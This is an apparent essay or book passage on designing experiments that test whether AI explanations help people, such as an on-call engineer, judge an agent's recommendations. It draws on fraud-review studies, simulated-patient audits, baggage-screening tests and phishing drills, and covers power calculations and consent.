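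In the first study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts saw 200 orders with only the order details, then 200 more with the risk score as well. In the last stage they also saw an explanation listing the six facts about the order that had moved the score most, with facts that pointed towards fraud in red and facts that pointed away from it in green. Each of three standard methods chose the facts for 300 orders. Half of all the orders were fraudulent.

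Amarasinghe and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, then repeated the experiment with these changes:

- They restored the real share of fraud among reviewed orders, which was 15%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- The main score was money lost, and no longer the share of right decisions.
- Two extra conditions showed explanations made of randomly chosen facts, or of irrelevant ones such as whether the price contained a 4.
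- Each condition had 500 orders.

| Analysts saw the order details and | Right decisions, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Right decisions, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 62% | 60 | 77% | 9.5% | 79 |
| the risk score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 8.9% | 51 |
| the score and a real explanation (range of three methods) | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 |
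| the score and random facts | – | – | 83% | 9.0% | 56 |
| the score and irrelevant facts | – | – | 81% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the 2021 study, the risk score made the analysts faster but no more accurate than chance. Explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the analysts still did best with the order details alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report no significant difference between the score with explanations and the score alone.

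In 2022, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, and the explanations brought no measurable further improvement. Two of the three explanation methods made the analysts significantly slower. The real explanations made them feel better informed. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of 27% to 36% with a real explanation. They trusted the random and irrelevant explanations less, but decided about as well with them as with the real ones.

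The random condition helps separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of showing any explanation at all. In the reanalysis by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews raised accuracy by about 7 points. Highlighting the words that mattered raised it by 10 points, which was not clearly more. Perhaps any highlighting made people more willing to follow the AI, which was right far more often than they were.

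### Counting money instead of mistakes

With fraud at its real rate, an analyst who approved every order would make the right decision 85% of the time, which is more often than the analysts did in any condition. The share of right decisions is therefore a poor measure of their work. Amarasinghe and colleagues used a score they call percent dollar regret, which is the revenue lost through mistakes as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in:

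[Σ over rejected genuine orders (β + δλ)v + Σ over approved frauds αv] ÷ Σ over all genuine orders (1 + λ)v

Here v is the value of the order in dollars. The other values come from the retailer's data and from talking to the analysts:

- λ = 3, because a customer's later orders should be worth three times the present one.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a customer whose order is rejected gives up on the purchase.
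- δ = 0.1 is the chance that the customer never comes back.
- α = 3 is the cost of an approved fraud as a multiple of its value, including the risk of attracting more fraud. (The paper prints −3, but the formula needs a positive loss.)

Rejecting a genuine order therefore costs 0.8 times its value (0.5 + 0.1 × 3), and approving a fraud costs three times its value. Suppose an analyst reviews two genuine orders, for $100 and $300, and a fraudulent one for $200. Perfect decisions would bring in 4 × $400 = $1,600. The table shows what happens if she makes one mistake.

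| Mistake | Right decisions | Loss | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the genuine $100 order | 2 of 3 | $80 | 5% |
| Rejects the genuine $300 order | 2 of 3 | $240 | 15% |
| Approves the fraudulent $200 order | 2 of 3 | $600 | 37.5% |

Counting correct decisions gives the three mistakes equal weight, although the worst costs more than seven times as much as the mildest. The score also shows that the analysts did better than if they had approved every order. They lost 9% to 12% of the possible revenue, while approving everything would lose about 13% if genuine and fraudulent orders have the same average value.

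The choice of measure can change which explanation looks best. LIME, one of the three methods, had the highest share of right decisions in 2022 (83.2%) but also the largest loss of revenue (11.6%). These differences could be due to chance.

The weights are partly guesswork, so Amarasinghe and colleagues tried many other values. No combination produced a significant difference between conditions in revenue lost. They counted every order passed to a senior colleague as correctly decided and added ten minutes to the decision time.

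### Why the results differed

The new scoring method does not explain the change by itself. If the analysts had made errors at their 2021 rates on orders of which 15% were fraudulent, roughly 72% of their decisions would have been right with the risk score alone and 78% to 80% with an explanation. If all orders had the same value, the lost revenue would have been about 14% with the score alone and 12% with an explanation. Explanations would still have looked helpful, so either the analysts behaved differently in the second study or the first result was luck.

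In 2021, the best explanation beat the score alone by about 9 points, but this could plausibly be due to luck because the 95% margin of error on the difference is also about 9 points. The comparison group had also done unusually badly, scoring 51%, which would make almost any alternative look good.

The share of fraud may also have changed the analysts' behaviour. People used to finding fraud in 15% of the orders they review will approve too many when the true share is 50%. With the score alone, the analysts caught only 25% of the frauds in 2021 and 49% in 2022. The option to pass on difficult orders probably mattered less, because the analysts used it for only 1% to 3% of orders once they had the score.

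Practice is harder to rule out. In both studies, analysts saw the order details first, then the score, and the explanations last, so any improvement or fatigue over time would look like an effect of the added information. The analysts had also already used the explanations in the first study when they began the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect the analysts were learning to ignore the explanations, since they worked faster with the random ones at the end than with the first real ones.

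We can't tell which of these explanations is right, because the researchers changed several things at once. Slough and Tyson prove more generally that we can learn from two studies whether an effect carries over to a new setting only if both make the same comparison and measure the result in the same way. Otherwise, the results may differ because of the studies' designs. Adding more studies reduces random error but makes such mismatches a bigger problem.

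The second study is still better evidence about these analysts' work, because it copied that work more closely and had more data. But it is less informative about deference queries. The analysts reviewed hundreds of past orders with no money at stake, and one found this much less stressful than the real job. They also got no feedback on their mistakes, which they normally receive periodically. The lack of feedback made the experiment less like real fraud review but, by accident, more like the engineer's situation.

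### Who takes part in these experiments

Few studies involve professionals doing their own work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. The tasks included identifying leaves and birds, predicting incomes, approving loans, planning trips and navigating a maze. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. In half of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that their participants or tasks limited what the results could show.

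In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that 12 of 41 papers reported tests with the system's intended expert users. Ziadeh and Knoche also looked for automation bias, a tendency to accept an AI's recommendations over one's own judgement. Crowd workers with no stake in the task often showed it, as did medical students and other specialists on tasks outside their normal work. Three studies of experts doing their usual tasks found much weaker signs of it, and four more found none.

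This suggests that ordinary experiments exaggerate overreliance among professionals. But Ziadeh and Knoche compared different studies, not randomly assigned groups, and the crowd workers more often had to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present. Experts can also rely too much on AI. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study sometimes changed right answers to match the AI's wrong ones.

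The on-call engineer has the professionals' expertise and reasons to care, but she may know little more about a fault that has never happened than a crowd worker knows about birds.

### Five conditions, one experiment at a time

The table compares some of the main experiments described so far with the five conditions of a difficult deference query. A question mark means the entry is uncertain.

| Experiment | Deadline | Real stakes | Rare | Single decision | No feedback in the main task |
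|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | No | At most small pay | No | No | Yes |
| Spillner and colleagues, student dropouts | No | At most small pay | No | No | Yes |
| Swaroop and colleagues, alien puzzles | Countdown that people could overrun | $3 for the best performer in a group | No | No | ? |
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour images | Ten seconds for half the images | No | No | No | ? |
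| Wen and colleagues, arguments and programs | Three or ten minutes | Small bonus | No | No | ? |
| Haduong and Smith, hotel reviews | 30 seconds for some people | Up to 80 cents per error for others | No | No | Yes |
| Jones and colleagues, third experiment | Five minutes per conversation | No | No | No | For some people |
| Lane and colleagues, MIT Solve | Two-and-a-half-minute countdown | Real applicants | No | No | Yes |
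| Amarasinghe and colleagues, fraud | No, but speed counted | No | No | No | Yes |

The second premise of the opening argument was that most experiments lack the conditions of a deference query. The table supports this for rarity and single decisions, which none of these experiments reproduced. Experiments on pilots facing surprise emergencies and on automation that fails once in a session came closer, but they did not test AI explanations.

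Several experiments withheld feedback during the main task, as happens in a real query, so the premise is overstated on this point. But some of them, including those by Vasconcelos and colleagues and by Benk and Miller, gave feedback in practice rounds, so participants began the test with some idea of how reliable the AI was, which the engineer may never have. An hour without feedback is also a poor approximation of years without it, during which false impressions of the agent can become fixed.

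Researchers have studied deadlines and stakes separately, but seldom together and hardly ever with real losses. The MIT Solve experiment comes closest to combining the conditions. It had real applicants and a countdown, and evaluators had no way to find out who was right. But each evaluator judged at least ten entries in a row, and none of the entries was an emergency.

### In defence of simple experiments

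The most important reason to simplify a study is that a simple experiment can show what caused a result. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues could make an explanation easier to check while keeping everything else the same. If a bank introduces explanations in the same month that a new manager arrives and fraud surges, nobody can tell which of the three changed the analysts' decisions.

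*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) describes the same trade-off in education. A study in a real classroom has high ecological validity, meaning it resembles the situation of interest, but students change classes or drop out halfway through. A laboratory study can give convincing evidence of an effect that holds only in a narrow range of settings.

Realistic studies also tend to produce less data. The fraud studies used every available analyst, but there were only three, so the researchers could randomise orders but not people. Data on deference queries would be even harder to collect. If each engineer answers three a year, collecting 200 answers would take 67 engineers a full year, and each answer would concern a different fault. That variation could easily hide a real difference between two explanations.

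Defenders of simplified studies can add that an effect's direction may carry over even when its size does not. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, for example, more transparent advice still helped people under the shorter time limit. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people who answered before seeing the advice overrelied on it less than people who saw it first, both with and without clocks. The difference was apparently three times as large with clocks (15 percentage points) as without them (5 points).

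### When causes interact

Causes may interact, so the effect of one may depend on the presence of another. Researchers who study conditions one at a time can then get every result right and still wrongly predict what the combination will do. The invented figures below show how many right decisions per hundred an explanation adds.

| | Familiar fault | Unfamiliar fault |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | +6 | +4 |
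| Four-minute deadline | +4 | −3 |

The explanation causes three extra mistakes when there is a deadline and the faults are unfamiliar. An experiment that tested either condition alone would find that the explanation still helps. Each condition alone reduces the benefit by two points, so a designer who added the two reductions together would expect the explanation to produce two more right decisions when both conditions apply.

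An engineer in a hurry can spot a false claim about a familiar fault from experience, and an engineer with plenty of time can look up a claim about a fault she doesn't know. At 02:40, the engineer facing an unfamiliar fault has neither experience nor time, so a persuasive message may be all she has to go on.

Researchers can test for an interaction, where one factor changes the effect of another, with a factorial design, which randomly assigns both factors and covers every combination. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and governance, recommends this design as especially strong evidence of an interaction but warns that it may cost too much. With two equally common versions of each factor, measuring how much a deadline changes an explanation's effect takes about four times as many decisions as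 measuring the effect itself with the same precision.

Interactions are possible in any experiment, so that possibility alone is not a good reason to dismiss a result. A critic should be able to name the condition that would change the result and explain how. This is easy for a 600-word explanation that people tested without time pressure, because reading it could use up most of the engineer's four minutes. It is much harder for a direct link to the backup's last health check, which should save her time however long she has.

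## Designing a study that matches real queries

Testing whether the conditions of a deference query combine badly requires an experiment that includes all of them at once. The hypothetical study below shows what that would take. Its figures are illustrative.

### One query in two weeks

The researchers give each on-call engineer a simulated online shop to look after for two weeks. An agent runs the shop and sends her a few ordinary requests a day, such as restarting a stuck service. She can see how those turn out. She carries a pager during agreed hours. She knows that the shop is simulated and that something unusual may happen, but not what or when.

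At a random time in the second week, the agent sends her one deference query:

1. The message describes a fault she hasn't met, recommends switching to the backup and starts a four-minute countdown. It also states the default, which is that the agent will wait if she doesn't answer.
2. A random draw decides what else the message contains. A third of the engineers get nothing more, a third get the agent's explanation, and a third get an irrelevant text of the same length, such as a true account of how the shop stores old invoices.
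3. A second draw decides whether the recommendation is right. For half the engineers in each group, the main database is about to recover, so switching is a mistake. The logs hold enough evidence for a careful engineer to tell.
4. Once she has answered or run out of time, a simulated colleague takes over the incident. She learns the result only after the last participant has finished.

Her pay depends on what the shop loses. She starts with a bonus of $360, and the researchers divide the losses assumed earlier by 20. A needless switch costs her $90, refusing a necessary one costs $300, and each minute she takes costs $15. The ratio between the costs of the two mistakes is unchanged, so her threshold for refusing stays at about 77%. Even the worst outcome, refusing a necessary switch after four minutes, costs no more than the bonus, so each additional loss always reduces her pay.

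Comparing the explanation with no text shows whether it is worth the time it takes to read. Comparing it with the irrelevant text, a control Amarasinghe and colleagues also used, shows whether its content matters. The researchers also record which logs each engineer opens, to see how much she checks.

### Doctors who didn't know which patient was acting

The query has to arrive unannounced because people behave differently when they know a test has begun. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers train simulated patients to present the same symptoms to many doctors, who don't know which of their patients is acting.

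*Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (Sylvia, Xue and colleagues, 2017) reports 274 such visits. Each visitor complained of a cough and fever and, if the doctor asked, mentioned night sweats and weight loss. Doctors handled 41% of the visits correctly, even though a referral or a chest X-ray was enough to count as correct. When the researchers later acted out the same case openly, the doctors' success rate was 45 percentage points higher. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors in Delhi ordered the right tests 62 percentage points more often in a similar open exercise than in unannounced visits. An engineer who does well in a scheduled drill may likewise know what to do but not do it on an ordinary night.

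In *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error*, Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey (2011) found that knowing a patient is acting can affect performance more than years of training. They compared 111 qualified physicians, who saw actors without being told, with 59 final-year medical students, who knew the patients were acting. The physicians' odds of planning appropriate care were less than half the students'. The data came from two separate studies, so other differences between them may also have contributed.

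Doctors sometimes realize that a simulated patient is an actor. In *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients* (Kahan, Liu and colleagues, 2004), trainee doctors detected the simulated patient in 45 of 104 visits and performed substantially better in those visits. The actors played problem drinkers, and some were detected because they didn't behave like drinkers or came from a different social class than the clinic's usual patients.

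Our engineers know that the shop is simulated, so the study can hide only the timing and content of the query. That may be enough to change how they perform. The Chinese doctors had agreed about five weeks earlier to a visit "at some point in the next six months", and they still did much worse than in the open exercise. But six months is a vaguer warning than two weeks, so the researchers should ask each engineer afterwards whether she was expecting a query when it came. They should not simply drop those who say yes, because if one kind of message looks more staged than another, dropping them would leave groups that are no longer comparable.

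### Fake bombs and fake emails

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these fake items with their results in covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items to the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the fakes also did better in the covert tests. Overall, though, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fakes, so the fakes were more useful for ranking screeners than for estimating how many real items they would find.

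One reason may be that many fakes look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images. About 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software placed the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed it in a bag. Engineers could similarly recognise a staged fault if, for instance, every log began at the same minute.

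The usual score is also incomplete because it measures only the share of fakes that a screener catches, so someone who flagged every bag would score 100%. A study that included only wrong recommendations would have the same defect.

Frequent tests change the behaviour they measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searching for a rare letter found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra ones, apparently because targets no longer seemed so rare. Airports want that effect, but it would ruin a study of how people respond to rare events. Buser and colleagues add that screeners who only ever see fake threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contained no fake. An engineer who received mostly drills might likewise start treating a real query as a drill. For both reasons, our study sends each engineer only one query.

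Many organisations also send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to get people to click a harmful link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of a hospital system for eight months. Some saw training material when they clicked, while a control group saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email made far more difference, as only 1.8% of recipients fell for one about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy.

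If the study used only one database fault, we would learn mostly about that fault. Our researchers should write ten or more faults and use each one equally often in every group. The agent should write all the explanations the same way, whether its recommendation is right or wrong. If researchers wrote them by hand, they could make the explanations for wrong recommendations unusually easy or hard to see through.

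Tests without consequences can backfire. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 fake phishing emails sent to university employees in 17 rounds. Employees who clicked and then engaged with the training page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that making a mistake without consequences may have emboldened them. Employees chose whether to engage, so other differences between them could also explain the result. It is still a reason to give the engineers' mistakes consequences.

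Participants can also tell one another about the test. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) randomly divided staff into 30 groups to make it less likely that colleagues would warn one another. *Don't blink*, a study of whether physicians notice an abnormality planted in a radiology report, enrolled everyone within one week for the same reason. Our researchers could limit recruitment to a few engineers from each company and test everyone within the same two weeks.

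### One answer from each person

A rejection rate can't be calculated for an engineer who answers only one query, so the researchers have to calculate rates across people. For each kind of message, they find the share of people who rejected the advice when it was wrong and the share who rejected it when it was right, then put both shares into the earlier formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). The figures below are invented.

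| Message | Wrong advice rejected (H) | Right advice rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Explanation that helps people tell | 55% | 20% | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Explanation that only makes people suspicious | 55% | 32% | 0.59 | 0.17 |

Both explanations cut wrong approvals from 60% to 45%. As with explanations A and B earlier, they differ only in how participants respond to correct recommendations.

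Missed deadlines belong in neither column, but the researchers should check whether the conclusion changes if they count each one as a refusal.

The group's d′ is usually lower than that of a typical member. Suppose all the engineers are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but some need more evidence than others before they reject it. If their personal criteria follow a normal curve with standard deviation s, then

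group d′ = individual d′ ÷ √(1 + s²)

With an individual d′ of 1 and s = 1, the group's d′ is only 0.71. Random assignment gives each group a similar mix of trusting and suspicious engineers, so comparisons between messages remain fair unless a message makes the engineers' criteria more or less alike.

The rates also can't show how any one engineer would behave next time. If 40% of a group rejects wrong advice, each member may have a 40% chance of rejecting it, or 40% of them may always reject it while the rest never do. A company would want better messages in the first case but might want different people on call in the second.

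The airport data show how little a single answer reveals about a person. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. Buser and colleagues found that a screener's score needed about 100 fake threats to reach a reliability of 0.7. They confirmed that reliability grows with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

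reliability of k tests = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the reliability of one test. If 100 tests give 0.7, one test gives about 0.02. An employer who judged engineers by one query each would be rewarding and punishing them almost at random.

### How many engineers

Suppose 60% of engineers approve a wrong recommendation without an explanation, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 45%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

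n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 0.60 and 0.45, this comes to 7.85 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170.

All 170 must receive a wrong recommendation, because only engineers who receive one can approve it. Testing three kinds of message therefore requires 510 engineers with wrong recommendations, and an equal number with right ones brings the total to 1,020. The bonuses alone could cost up to $367,000.

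The study also makes two main comparisons, the explanation against no text and against the irrelevant text, which raises the risk of a false positive. Ho and colleagues addressed this by dividing the 5% significance level among their comparisons. Testing each of ours at 2.5% raises the required sample to about 206 engineers per group, or 1,236 in total.

Even 170 people per group would be too few to show that an explanation improved sensitivity. In the invented table, d′ rises from 0.59 to 0.97, but each figure combines two uncertain rates, so the researchers would have only about a 45% chance of detecting the rise. They would need about 400 people per group, or 2,400 engineers in all, for 80% power.

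Smaller effects would be impractical to detect, since detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,530 engineers per group. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference. They could reach that number because everyone at the hospital has an email account, but few organisations have thousands of on-call engineers.

### Fifty answers from each person

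Ordinary experiments avoid this problem by asking each participant for dozens of decisions. But one person's answers resemble each other, so they carry less information about people in general than the same number of answers from different people. If any two answers from one person have a correlation of ρ, then m answers carry about as much information as

m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 50 decisions are worth 50 ÷ 15.7, or about three.

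The correlation varies widely between tasks. In the data that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees clicked on 20.0% of the fake emails that followed one they had clicked on, and on 9.3% of the others. The difference gives a rough correlation of 0.11, so 50 answers would be worth about eight independent ones. Employees were more consistent in reporting suspicious emails. Those who had reported the previous one reported the next 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for everyone else, so 50 answers would be worth only two or three. The correlation for the airport's fake threats was about 0.02, so 50 answers would be worth about 24.

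At a correlation of 0.3, about 54 engineers making 50 decisions each would match 170 engineers making one. Finding 54 engineers is much easier, and if each of them sees both kinds of message, their personal habits largely cancel out. Repetition is an efficient way to compare explanations for routine requests. For a rare query, however, only 54 of those 2,700 decisions would be an engineer's first.

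### Sixty-four groups or four

This study shows whether an explanation helps under realistic conditions, but if the explanation fails, it doesn't show which condition is responsible. The most thorough way to find out is to vary all five conditions (the deadline, the stakes, rarity, the single decision and the lack of feedback). Each can be present or absent, which makes 2⁵ = 32 settings. Each setting needs one group with the explanation and one without, so there would be 64 groups. With 170 people per group, the researchers would need 10,880 engineers who get wrong recommendations and another 10,880 who get right ones. Some settings would also be pointless, such as those that give feedback to engineers who make only one decision, because they have no later decision to use it in.

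A cheaper design starts with two settings, a realistic one with all five conditions and an ordinary experiment with none of them. In the ordinary experiment, people handle a series of low-stakes requests with no deadline and get feedback after each. Testing both settings with and without the explanation makes four groups. Suppose the explanation cuts wrong approvals from 60% to 45% in the ordinary setting and makes no difference in the realistic one. Detecting that contrast would take about 340 people per group, or 1,350 in all, if the analysis counts one decision per person and everyone gets a wrong recommendation.

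If the explanation works about equally well in both settings, designers have some reason to keep testing similar explanations in the cheaper, less realistic one. If it doesn't, researchers can remove one condition at a time from the realistic setting. This adds five settings with two groups each, for a total of 14 groups. If the explanation starts to help once the deadline is removed, the deadline was part of what kept it from helping.

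Removing conditions one at a time can mislead researchers when either of two conditions is enough to spoil the explanation. If the deadline alone would stop engineers from checking, and so would the fear of a large loss, removing just one changes nothing and both look harmless. The researchers can guard against this by also adding conditions one at a time to the ordinary setting. This adds ten groups, for a total of 24, which is still well under half of 64.

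### Consent to a surprise

In our study, we conceal when the query will come, how often the recommendation is wrong, and that some of the texts are irrelevant. We don't lie about the pay or pretend that the shop is real. Researchers have concealed much more in some existing tests.

| Test | What people agreed to |
|---|---|
| Simulated patients in rural China | A visit at some point in the next six months |
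| Simulated patients in Mumbai and Patna | Nothing, because two ethics committees waived the doctors' consent |
| Fake phishing at a hospital system | Nothing specific, though employees knew that such tests took place |

The committees in the Indian case, described in *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, accepted that asking for consent would make the actors easier to detect and that the risk was minimal. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training, obtained a waiver on the grounds that people who expect deception change their behaviour. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) neither asked participants for informed consent nor debriefed them.

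A consent waiver would be hard to justify for our study. The engineers have to sign up for two weeks of work anyway, and the Chinese study found a large gap between open and unannounced tests even though the doctors had consented in advance. Professionals will often agree to such tests. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020), 59 of 64 primary care providers in New Jersey volunteered for unannounced visits.

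Testing people without their consent can provoke a backlash. Rhodes and Miller (2012) describe a US government plan to send simulated patients to measure access to primary care, which officials shelved after a controversy about "government spying" on doctors. *Simulation-based education* warns that even clinicians who agreed to the idea months earlier can feel betrayed by an unannounced simulated patient. The consent form should therefore state plainly that the agent may give bad advice and that the engineer may lose part of her bonus by following it. This warning might make her more suspicious than usual, but it would affect all the groups equally.

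Employers should not see individual results. The hospital told its staff that their performance in the phishing tests would not affect their employment. In our study, a promise like this also keeps employers from judging engineers on results that are almost entirely due to chance.

The bonus can be unfair, because an engineer who happens to get a wrong recommendation may lose money that a colleague with a right one would have kept. Johnson avoided this by telling participants that mistakes would reduce their bonus and then paying everyone in full. That is kinder, but it deceives participants, and people who hear about it may not believe the next study. Researchers who prefer to be truthful can pay according to the result, explain beforehand that luck plays a part, and set the fixed pay high enough to make the fortnight worthwhile without the bonus.

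The study has to create some stress, so the researchers can limit but not remove it. Engineers should choose which nights they are available and be able to stop at any time without losing their fixed pay. Nobody should take part while on call for a real employer, because a simulated alarm could distract them from a real one.

Debriefing has to wait until the last engineer has finished, or early participants could warn later ones. Meanwhile, some will spend days wondering whether they made an expensive mistake. At the debriefing, the researchers should tell each engineer whether the recommendation was right, where the evidence was, and how many others gave the same answer. Johnson also asked participants to confirm their consent once they knew about the deception. Our participants should have the same choice, but if those who approved bad advice withdraw more often, the study will underestimate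 how often engineers approve it.

### What no study can reproduce

No real orders are at risk in a simulated shop, and losing $300 in bonus pay won't make the engineer afraid of having harmed customers or of facing her manager.

The fault is also new only to her. The researchers built it and know whether the database would have recovered, so they can score her answer. When nobody has seen a fault before, there may be no known correct answer to score against, and the agent's explanation may be wrong in ways that nobody thought to include in a test.

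A two-week study also cannot reproduce what an engineer forgets in the four months between queries, or the confidence she may gain from years of approvals that nobody checked.

*Simulated patients and their reality* argues that simulated patients can be useful even when they can't replace real ones. Actors didn't have to be perfect copies of sick people for us to learn that doctors treat them differently when they know about the test. Similarly, a comparison of two messages using simulated queries can be informative even if every engineer is calmer than she would be in a real outage, provided that calm doesn't favour one of the messages.

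A company could make the study more realistic by staging a query on its own live system, as organisations already do when they test staff with simulated phishing emails, and secretly blocking the switch if the engineer approves it. She would believe that real orders were at stake, but she might try to repair the database by hand and cause a real outage.
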